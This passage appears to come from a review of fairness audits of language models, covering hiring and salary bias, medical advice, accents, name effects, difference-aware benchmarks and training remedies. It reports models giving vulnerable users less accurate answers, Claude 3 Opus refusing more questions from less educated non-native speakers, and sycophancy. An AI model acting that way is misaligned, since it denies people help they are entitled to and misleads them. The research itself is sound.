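Many more individual decisions flipped than these averages show. GPT-3.5 decided differently in 1,396 of the race pairs (5.8 percent), favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate was 15.2 percent, about five times its average gap. Gao and colleagues did not compare two white names with each other, so it is unclear how many of these flips were related to race. Some could come from the model reacting erratically to names, or from the variation between identical runs that can remain at a temperature of zero.

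Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. That comparison needs care, because the same gap in percentage points is a larger relative difference when the callback rate is low. Adding 3.2 points to a rate of 6.5 percent raises an applicant's chances by about half, but if a model calls back 60 percent of applicants, adding 2.12 points raises them by less than 4 percent.

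They describe their main finding as a reversal between model generations, and suggest that developers caused it by changing post-training, the stage that adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from the older generation. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and non-white people on DiscrimEval. The tasks differed, so this doesn't refute the suggestion, but the developer's choices may matter more than the year.

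According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software is used by nearly all Fortune 500 companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Which sex do hiring models favour?

Other hiring audits found different results about sex from those of Gao and colleagues, and from one another. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises two of them. JobFair tested ten models on real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. David Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions, and nearly all the models preferred women. In *FAIRE* (2025), models scored and ranked résumés. Researchers at the University of Washington had three models rank résumés with different names.

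| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one applicant | GPT-3.5 favoured men; ten of twelve later models favoured women |
| JobFair | Evaluate real résumés | Seven of ten models disfavoured men in at least one industry |
| *FAIRE* | Rank résumés | Two GPT-4o models favoured women; two Claude 3.5 models favoured men |
| University of Washington | Rank résumés | Models favoured women's names in 11% of comparisons and white names in 85% |

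Differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement between audits. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but in JobFair it was biased against men in every industry tested.

Whether a model scores résumés or ranks them seems to greatly affect the bias an audit finds. When Claude 3.5 Haiku scored résumés for *FAIRE*, it slightly favoured women, for example by a tenth of a point in agriculture. When it ranked them, it favoured men, who had an average rank of 1.37 compared with 1.63 for women. If each ranking involved two people, as those averages suggest, Haiku put the man first 63 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 89 percent of the time. A ranking forces the model to put somebody first even when it would have scored the two almost equally, so a tiny preference can decide nearly every case. The order of the résumés can also affect the ranking. If a model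 tends to prefer the first candidate it reads, and the tester always lists the man first, the result looks like a preference for men. Testers can avoid this by running every comparison in both orders.

The Washington models were embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers, and they ranked résumés by how close these numbers were to those for the job description. Unlike chatbots, they had not been trained to answer questions politely or to avoid discriminating in conversation, so their preference for men and white names is compatible with recent chatbots' preference for women and Black names. The percentages count statistical comparisons that came out significantly in one direction, so "85 percent" does not mean that 85 percent of white applicants ranked higher.

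The wording of the job advertisement may add to the disagreement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how the tester frames the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. No study in the table varied the answer format, the advertisement and the models together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Salary advice for men and women

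In hiring, a model can judge applicants for an employer or advise the applicants themselves. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), at Harvard and MIT, tested such advice with 86,000 requests.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests for help with a job negotiation. The imaginary users were marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, aged 35 or 45, and said whether they were men or women. With everything else equal, the recommended salary averaged 2,408 dollars higher for men than for women (95 percent confidence interval 2,097 to 2,720).

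The second experiment, whose hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. This time only a first name and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex. Every model recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from 1,594 dollars for Llama 3.3 70B to 15,915 dollars for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 5,820 dollars across the four models, or about 2,450 dollars without Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size.

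The models also gave men and women different priorities, although no request mentioned children or a preference for flexible hours. In the open-ended advice, 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in answers to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in answers to men. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, with odds ratios of 2.32 and 2.26, while stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. Separately, 500 American adults rated how strongly each item was associated with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly an item was associated with the breadwinner, the more the models tended to favour it for men (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

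Three of these four models were also in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, where GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap between men and women, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. But all three recommended higher salaries for men, so it makes little sense to call a model biased towards one sex without naming the task. The results may differ because a one-word hiring decision closely resembles the textbook case of discrimination, which developers train models to avoid. A salary target has no obvious right answer, so models may draw on what men and women typically earn. Neither study tested this explanation.

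Many details besides sex can change the advice. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) varied the university and degree subject of imaginary graduates for several versions of ChatGPT. The university substantially affected the recommendations of every version, though often inconsistently across versions. Graduates of the University of Phoenix-Online got lower recommendations than graduates of fake universities, and most versions gave comparatively high recommendations to graduates of Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry. Some sensitivity to education is reasonable in salary advice, but this pattern suggests that the recommendations depended on associations with a university's name rather than on information about the graduates.

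Single examples exaggerate the typical gap. The Next Web (2025) reported on an earlier study of five models, in which OpenAI's o3 suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and an otherwise identical man for $400,000. The average gaps Born and colleagues measured are a small fraction of that difference. They needed thousands of pairs of answers because random sampling alone can make the two answers in one pair differ widely.

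### Patients and the way they write

Audits in medicine can compare a model's recommendations with what a doctor would do, as Mahmud Omar and colleagues did in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They took 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented, and gave each to nine models in 32 versions. One version omitted the patient's background, and each of the others added a label, such as Black, homeless or high-income, without changing the clinical details.

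The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income.

Counting how much care each group receives would miss part of the problem with these gaps, because an unnecessary invasive procedure harms a patient, and a missing scan can too. The comparison with doctors shows which recommendations were excessive. However, the labels were explicit, and a doctor might mention homelessness in a record because it affects where the patient can recover.

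A patient's background can also show in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues edited patients' messages and asked four models to recommend what to do next. The edits changed or removed the patient's sex, added typos or extra spaces, or made the tone hesitant or dramatic, but kept the clinical facts the same. The edits made the models 7 to 9 percent more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home. Dramatic and colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made more mistakes for women, even after the researchers had removed explicit references to sex.

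The last result fits the earlier point that deleting a field doesn't delete the information in it. The typos also matter because people who write in a second language or have little practice with computers make more of them. If a model sends patients with typos home more often, it will treat these groups worse on average, although no edit to a name or a label would reveal it. Testers would normally cover typos under perturbation robustness, as accidents that can happen to anybody, but an audit of attributes should also include small input changes that are more common in some people's inputs.

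Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested for a similar disadvantage in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026). They put a short biography of the user before factual questions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when the user had less education or weaker English, and least accurately when the user had both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. These models are now old, but the design has an advantage over hiring and salary audits because the questions had known answers, so a change in the output was either an improvement or a mistake.

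### The same words in another accent

An accent can cause problems in two ways when a model takes speech as input. First, the software may transcribe the words incorrectly. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription systems get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers', and that some employers use such systems to process and score job interviews. A model that then processes the transcript may treat the text fairly and still penalise the speaker because of the transcription errors. Second, the model may get the words right but respond differently because of the voice.

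*VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real people to measure how much a model's answers shift between groups of speakers. On a collection of 24 speakers of English as a second language, the average bias score was 8.25 for requests for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. Another collection of recordings had shown the same contrast, and models with stronger accent bias on one collection tended to have stronger accent bias on the other (a rank correlation of 0.76). With only 24 people, each accent is represented by a few voices, so the effect of a speaker's pitch or pace could be mistaken for an effect of accent. The agreement between the two collections makes that less likely.

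A speech model can give polite but less helpful answers to speakers with some accents, which can be hard for a user to notice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models with six English accents in 2,880 interactions. LFM2-Audio's answers scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness when the speaker had a Southern British accent than when the speaker had an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, the best model overall, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The answers were equally respectful in 88 percent of comparisons.

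The evidence that accent affects scores is mixed. When a language model picked the best and worst answers from small sets instead of scoring each answer, no accent's results differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. The gaps in the scores may therefore be too small to affect which answer people would choose.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine speech-capable models relatively robust to demographic factors but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for an accent to have an effect, since the model can only change its answer by picking another option, whereas in open-ended advice the model can leave out a useful detail. As with salaries, bias seems to appear most easily where no single answer is clearly right.

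### Users' names in ChatGPT

All the audits described so far used requests that researchers wrote or selected, but a company that runs a chatbot can use what people really ask. OpenAI studies what it calls first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone whose résumé the chatbot evaluates. ChatGPT may have a user's name from an earlier conversation or the user's settings, and the name can then affect answers to unrelated questions.

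The researchers took real requests and generated answers to each one for users with different names. A second language model compared the answers and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. This let the researchers study a very large number of requests without having people read private conversations. In one case, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". An older model suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's name.

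The quality of the answers did not differ overall between groups of names. Where a name did change the answer, fewer than 1 percent of the changes reflected a harmful stereotype. This share was highest for open-ended tasks, such as writing a story. A model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's more than 90 percent of the time for sex stereotypes but less often for racial ones, so the results for race are less certain.

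OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers 66 tasks and six language models, and lists several limitations. The study was mostly in English and used common American names, two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Many users never share their name, and other information about them may separately affect the model's responses.

These results look much more reassuring than the salary audit, but the two are compatible. Suppose a chatbot advises Ashley to ask for $96,000 and Brian to ask for $99,000. Nobody comparing those two answers would see a harmful stereotype, because both are sensible and the difference could be chance. The bias shows only in the average over thousands of answers. A judge that looks at one pair at a time will therefore find the early-childhood projects but miss the $3,000 gap. Demir and colleagues add that the judge applies the same test to every task, without first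 deciding whether a difference would be appropriate for that task.

OpenAI has since tested new models on a harder version with more than 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o-mini's answers to them showed a lot of bias. The scores estimate how much biased answers differ between male and female names, and lower is better. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 0.0100, GPT-5.4 0.0088 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, 0.0112. There is no clear trend, and OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1.

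OpenAI divides the raw results by ten to get the scores, because it designed the requests to be about ten times as hard as ordinary use. GPT-5.5's raw result was about 0.11. Dividing by ten may not give an accurate estimate of ordinary use for every new model, because the requests target the weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini and a newer model might have different ones.

### What else a name reveals

Auditors swap Emily for Lakisha to change the applicant's race, but parents' choice of names also varies with their income, education and origins, and with the year. An employer or a model may respond to any of these, so the swap measures the effect of the name. This is the effect of race only if the two names differ in nothing else that the employer or model responds to.

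Using many names helps with some of this. If one name belongs to a notorious politician, forty others will dilute its influence. But if most of the Black names on the list suggest a poorer family than the white ones do, adding more like them won't help. The tester would have to choose names that people associate with the same class, or put strong evidence of class elsewhere on the form. Gao and colleagues took their lists from the field experiments, which makes their results comparable with those for employers but also carries over whatever else those names convey.

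Born and colleagues restricted their second experiment to names that sound white, and analysed the results by name. They accept that this only reduces the problem, since a name can still suggest an age or a social class. Because of the restriction, their figures also do not cover other groups, such as Black women.

Explicit labels avoid the ambiguity of names, but few applicants write "I am a white man" on a form, so a model may recognise the label as a sign of a test or treat it as something the user considers important. A name is more natural but is a weaker signal, because the model may infer nothing from it or infer the wrong thing. For DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues ran the same scenarios with labels and with names, and the effects were mostly smaller with names. Born and colleagues found a larger gap with names than with labels, but their two experiments also used different requests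 and sets of models, so the difference can't be attributed to the names alone.

### From a model's answer to a person's decision

An employer may ignore a model's recommendation, and a job candidate may ask for more than the chatbot suggested. Born and colleagues measured the advice but have no data on what users do with it. Earlier research shows that people's expectations before a negotiation affect what they get, so a lower target could plausibly lead to a lower salary. How much a 2,000-dollar difference in advice would change the final salary is unknown.

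In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, 528 people chose between job candidates who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men. Their choices showed little racial bias when they had no suggestions from an AI system. When they received suggestions from a simulated system that the researchers had made biased, their choices mirrored its bias. Having a person make the final decision therefore didn't correct the recommendations, at least in an experiment where participants didn't have to work with the candidates they picked.

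The researchers chose the level of bias in that simulated system. Most of the gaps Gao and colleagues measured in recent models are below two percentage points, and a recruiter who sees a few dozen recommendations could not notice or correct a bias that small. A recruiter who copied the recommendations would pass the bias on in full, while one who used them only to break ties might pass on almost none of it.

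## How people judge which attributes should not matter

Every audit of names and accents relies on a judgement that they should make no difference. Comparing outputs can't show whether that judgement is right, so somebody has to make it before the test starts, and it varies with the task. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two biographies that differ only in gender, which may deserve the same treatment from an employer but not from somebody looking for a date. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) criticises DiscrimEval for assuming that age and gender should matter no more in choosing a date than in deciding on a loan.

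### Swapping a word in an insult

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find rude comments. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes one that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Both sentences are harmless, so both should get a low score. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ in the same word, but on internet forums only "gay" is a common insult. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactual" for a pair like this, in which the inputs differ only in the attribute but should get different outputs.

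A classifier that has to give both sentences the same score must either let the insult through or block a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues therefore apply their fairness requirement only to pairs that deserve the same output, so someone has to identify the pairs that don't. To avoid most of that work, they rely mainly on comments that people have rated as non-toxic. A comment that is harmless about one group is usually harmless about most others, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. This method sometimes fails, as when a swap turns "black power" into "white power". Pairs that deserve different outputs aren't rare among toxic comments. A classifier trained to ignore identity words missed 83 toxic comments that an ordinary one had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

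### Kidney function, sex and race

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Men have more muscle on average, so the same level means something different for a man and a woman. For a 50-year-old with 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the standard equation in the United States gives about 74 for a man and 55 for a woman. A value that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. A chatbot that gave both patients the same reassurance would pass a sex-swap test but be wrong about the woman. The tool that doctors in German-speaking countries use to estimate fracture risk also takes sex into account, according to Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*.

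An earlier version of the kidney equation, from 2009, also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. The multiplier could delay care. American patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20, and the multiplier would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that leaves out race but still includes sex.

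The new equation's estimates tend to be slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else, so race still carried some statistical information when doctors decided to stop using it. An attribute can therefore count as "irrelevant" in the definition of attribute invariance even if it is correlated with the right answer. This case doesn't settle whether the rest of medicine should stop using race, since Wang and colleagues cite research in which models that took account of race were better at correcting for racial disparities.

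### A benchmark where some answers should differ

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They built eight new sets of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently, and half call for treating them the same. The model can pick either group or neither.

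Four of the sets are about facts, such as American law. A shop that bans headwear may forbid a job applicant's baseball cap, but it has to accommodate a hijab. The other four depend on values. In one question, the model has to decide whether a Lakota or a white contestant should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest. The intended answer is the white contestant. For a tiara, the intended answer is that either may wear it.

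The questions on affirmative action follow a numerical rule. The correct answer is different treatment if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and a minority group's share of it is less than 0.75 times that group's share of all workers. The correct answer is equal treatment if the job pays less than 0.85 times the median and neither group is especially underrepresented. Pay alone separates the two kinds of question, so a model could get full marks by naming the minority group for every well-paid job, without any information about who works in it.

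Wang and colleagues use two scores. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly picks one in 200 of 1,000 that call for equal treatment.

- Difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60.
- Contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

Guessing scores one third on both. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness, although it would do very well on most older benchmarks.

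The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, including DiscrimEval, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

On three of the larger models, the researchers tried four standard debiasing instructions from earlier work, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. Some correct factual answers also became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the value questions, but the models then also distinguished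 between groups where they shouldn't have.

### The same test on newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the value-based half of the benchmark on ten models, some of them recent. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. In their remedy, the model first decides whether group membership matters to the question, then answers it.

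The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action. The debiasing row averages the results of three follow-up prompts, one of which just repeated the question. The equal-treatment column follows from the other two because there are the same number of questions of each kind.

| Prompt | Right when groups should be treated differently | Right when groups should be treated equally | Right overall |
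|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Debiasing follow-up | 24.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Two steps | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

Neither debiasing nor the two-step method changed overall accuracy much, and it was never far above the 50 percent that a model would get by naming the minority group every time. The prompts mostly changed which mistake the model made, so measuring only difference awareness makes debiasing look very bad and the two-step method look very good. In the first step of the two-step method, the model classified group membership as relevant in 96.7 percent of the questions, when it was relevant in only half.

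When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct result of the first step, the model's overall accuracy rose to 85.9 percent. So for this model and this set of questions, the difficulty was in judging whether the group mattered rather than in acting on that judgment.

"Correct" here means correct according to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the affirmative-action questions assume such measures are needed to make up for past discrimination in employment. Somebody who rejects that assumption would mark many of the answers the other way, so a low score doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the situation or gave answers that fit the opposing view. Wang and colleagues suggest that users pick only the sets whose values they share, and advise against averaging across all eight.

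### Invariant, dependent or agnostic

Benchmarks like these have only two categories, equal and different treatment. Demir and colleagues add a third between them. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts and sorted the pairs into the three categories. The two prompts in each pair differ only in a reference to race (Black or white) or to sex.

| Label | What a good model does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
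| Invariant | Gives both users the same substance and tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Uses the information about race or sex | A request for notable female or male film-makers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair counts as dependent if the attribute changes what a correct answer contains. For instance, a question may make no factual sense for one of the two groups, or a list of notable people may need other names. A pair also counts as dependent if the two groups face different health risks, or if the resource that the user asks about is not the same for both. Whoever assigns this label must name the specific content that would differ. Positively framed requests are labeled invariant by default, and unclear cases are labeled agnostic. Even among the 1,144 pairs based on health questions, only 87 were labeled dependent.

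Demir and colleagues developed the labelling policy with domain experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol applied it to every pair. The team plans to release the pairs but not its scoring rubrics or the way it split the data, because it does not want to present its own view of which prompts call for invariance as the correct one. They acknowledge that their scheme contains contestable claims about when race or sex should change an answer. Their caution is understandable, since other developers could easily adopt published labels as a standard. But withholding this material also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how many of the 1,737 invariant pairs they would have classified differently.

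### How far people agree

When people relabelled the altered digits, the researchers could require 70 percent of them to agree on a new digit, and that many often did. Agreement about fairness is harder to get, and researchers have measured it less directly.

Demir and colleagues report how well three language models agreed when scoring answers against the rubrics. All three gave the same score in 65 to 81 percent of ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.26 to 0.39, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale and would often have matched by chance. These figures concern the quality of answers, so they don't show whether people would agree that a pair is invariant.

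Dorner and colleagues used software to rewrite online comments so that they mentioned a different group, then asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity classifier should treat the two versions alike. The workers said it should for more than 75 percent of the pairs. The rejected pairs can include asymmetric counterfactuals, where the change of group should matter, but also failed edits, because simple word replacement produces pairs like "white house" and "black house". Dorner and colleagues settled disagreements between workers by majority vote, so the single label for each pair doesn't show how close the vote was.

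Survey researchers usually ask the more general question of whether it is fair to use a given feature in a given decision, as in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), reports that people consider race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status, and that they care most about whether a feature is relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome. Some disagreement may therefore be about facts. Two people with the same principles will still disagree about a feature if only one of them thinks it causes reoffending.

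People's judgements also depend on their values. According to *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), very liberal respondents in an earlier study considered the use of various features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative respondents did. Another study it cites found people's judgements mostly consistent across six kinds of decision, which suggests that the task matters less than the dating example implies. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) surveyed computer science students before and after an hour-long lecture and discussion, and found that some of their views changed but didn't necessarily move closer together.

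Opinions also depend on which feature of a message signals an attribute. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), people considered whether a system should adapt its replies to features of a message that relate to the writer's identity. They were more willing to accept adaptation to writing style than to names. In the case study on names and gender, those who thought a system should never infer gender from a name were 7.6 times as likely to say that replies should never adapt.

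Experts also disagree. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation. Medical professionals and language-technology researchers had no strong consensus, although most multilingual medical benchmarks treat any difference between languages as an error. American medical respondents leaned slightly towards adaptation, unlike their German and Spanish colleagues. Language models that answered in the role of these professionals overestimated how many medical and language-technology respondents wanted the same answer in every language.

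An auditor can respond to such disagreement by publishing the share of people who thought each pair of inputs deserved equal treatment, and by reporting flip rates separately for clear and contested pairs. A flip is much stronger evidence of a fault when 95 percent of people consider the pair equivalent than when only 55 percent do.

### Whether "the same person with another race" makes sense

Suppose everyone agreed that race should not affect loans. Counterfactual fairness would still require a comparison between an applicant and the person they would have been with another race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, attacks this kind of comparison in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). (The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man.)

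The comparison treats race like a drug in a clinical trial, which an experimenter can give to one of two otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann objects that race can't be separated from the rest of a person's life in this way. Where people live, how others treat them and what their families could pass on to them are a large part of what it means to be Black or white in the United States. If an analyst holds all of that fixed, little more than skin colour is left to change. If the analyst changes it too, the result is somebody with a different life, and it's unclear how this is still the same applicant.

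Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal graphs. Anyone who draws an arrow from sex to income assumes modularity, meaning that this arrow can be altered without changing anything else, including what "sex" refers to. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it the social category it is. On this view, the link between sex and income is more like the link between being a landlord and having tenants than the link between smoking and cancer.

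If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there may be no fact about what Daniel would have earned as a woman. One analyst could imagine a woman who drives a bus and another a woman who never considered the job, and neither would be mistaken. The earlier results about counterfactuals that no data can reveal assume that there is such a fact and that the bank can't observe it.

### Changing the word and leaving the person alone

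Garg and colleagues acknowledge Kohler-Hausmann's concern and reply that they change only the words that signal identity in a text, not anyone's identity. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a comment, or "Daniel" with "Danielle" on a form, is well defined, and a tester can run the model on both versions.

The drawback is a narrower result. A bank can pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage women through other fields on the form, as the example of Daniel's income showed.

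The reply also does not keep social facts out of the test. Editing "That's so gay" requires no theory of sexual orientation, but judging whether the output should have stayed the same requires knowing that the phrase is an insult only because of how people have treated gay people. Changing a single word may also not be enough. "Christians go to church" becomes odd if only the first word changes, and writing a sensible counterpart, "Jews go to temple", already requires some knowledge of what the groups do.

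### Deciding which causal paths are acceptable

The other reply is path-specific fairness, the version of counterfactual fairness that forbids only some effects of an attribute. Garg and colleagues mention it as a way to specify legitimate uses of identity, and credit it to work by Chiappa and Gillam from 2018. Let a be a person's actual sex, a′ the other one, and M whatever lies on the acceptable paths, such as the choice of course in the Berkeley admissions case. The requirement is

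f(a′, M(a)) = f(a, M(a)).

On the left, sex changes everywhere except along the acceptable paths, where M keeps the value it actually had.

In the earlier causal model, men earned 6,000 dollars more than women, and Daniel earned 48,000 dollars. Suppose 4,000 dollars of that gap come from longer working hours and 2,000 from higher pay for the same work. The bank still approves applicants who score at least 0.60.

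| Effects of sex that count as acceptable | Daniel's income in the comparison | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42,000 | 0.58 | Refuse |
| Longer hours | $46,000 | 0.62 | Approve |
| Longer hours and higher pay | $48,000 | 0.64 | Approve |

Daniel's actual score is 0.64. The model is therefore unfair to women if no effect of sex is acceptable, and fair if both effects are. If only the effect of working hours is acceptable, his score changes but the decision doesn't, so the model is unfair if the requirement covers scores and fair if it covers only decisions.

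Unlike a name swap, this approach can address income, but it isn't neutral, because someone has to decide whether working hours should matter, as with the choice of course at Berkeley. It also needs a more detailed causal model than ordinary counterfactual fairness does. The bank has to estimate the income of the person in the middle row, who has a man's hours and a woman's pay.

Path-specific fairness doesn't resolve Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection either, because it relies on the modularity they reject. To separate the effect of hours from the effect of pay, an analyst must assume that one could change while the other, and the meaning of "woman", stayed the same. If doing more unpaid work at home is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, there is no separate path through working hours for the bank to accept or reject.

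## Training experiments that aim at invariance

After people decide that two inputs deserve the same answer, they still have to train the model to give it. The penalties of Veitch and colleagues do this with ordinary data, by removing statistical patterns. Other methods use the pairs themselves, much as adversarial training teaches a model to give an altered photograph the label of the original. A bank that wants the same recommendation for Daniel and Danielle can hide the name from the model, train on both versions of the form, or penalise any difference between the two scores. It can also change the model's internal computations or the rewards the model learns from.

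### Hiding, swapping and pairing identity words

Garg and colleagues tried three remedies for toxicity classifiers like the one that scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" very differently. They trained small networks on Wikipedia comments using a list of 35 identity words, and held out 12 others for testing.

- Blindness replaces every identity word on the list with the same placeholder. The model can tell that a comment mentions a group, but not which one.
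- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped, and gives each copy the label of the original.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference between the model's scores for a comment and for a swapped version of it.

With logit pairing, training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|.

J is the ordinary training loss, x′ is a randomly swapped version of the comment x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logit g(x) is the model's score before it becomes the probability f(x). The original probabilities of 98 percent for "gay" and 2 percent for "straight" correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds a penalty of 7.8λ.

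Garg and colleagues call their goal counterfactual token fairness. It requires the outputs for a text and each of its swapped versions to differ by no more than some tolerance. They measured it by averaging the difference in predicted probability over short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Average gap, listed words | Average gap, words kept back |
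|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 98% | 2% | 14.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Blindness | 61% | 61% | 0 | 9.0 points |
| Augmentation | 82% | 11% | 12.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 14% | 14% | 0.2 points | 7.6 points |

Blindness gives both sentences the same score by design but still marks both as toxic. Augmentation did little, perhaps because it labels each sentence separately and never compares the two outputs. Logit pairing worked very well for the words on the list but helped only slightly with others, so the model seems to have learned mostly that these particular words don't matter.

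Blindness could even widen the gap between two sentences' scores. The original classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" a 28 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are Christian" a 4 percent chance. Because "Christian" was one of the held-out words, blindness raised the scores to 61 and 16 percent, increasing the difference from 24 to 45 points.

Swapping one word at a time also misses cases where several words have to change together. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, turns "She is going to church" into "He is going to temple" and adds such sentences to the training data with the labels of the original sentences. One version of the method also substitutes antonyms for words that influenced the prediction, so "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman" and keeps the original label. A classifier meant to detect rudeness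 would learn excessive invariance from such examples.

### Answering as if the user had given no opinion

Consistency training uses a chatbot's own answer to one prompt as the target for another, because a text answer has no single score to pair. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) apply this method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They treat the user's stated opinion as an irrelevant cue, and sycophancy as a failure to be invariant to it.

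1. The model answers a "clean" prompt, such as a multiple-choice question that asks for the sum of 2 and 2.
2. The researchers add a cue to make a "wrapped" prompt, in which the user says they like the option "5".
3. They train the model to give its answer to the clean prompt when it receives the wrapped one.

James Chua and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes its loss for a single pair as

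−log π(y | wrapped prompt),

where y is the saved answer and π is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is close to zero if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

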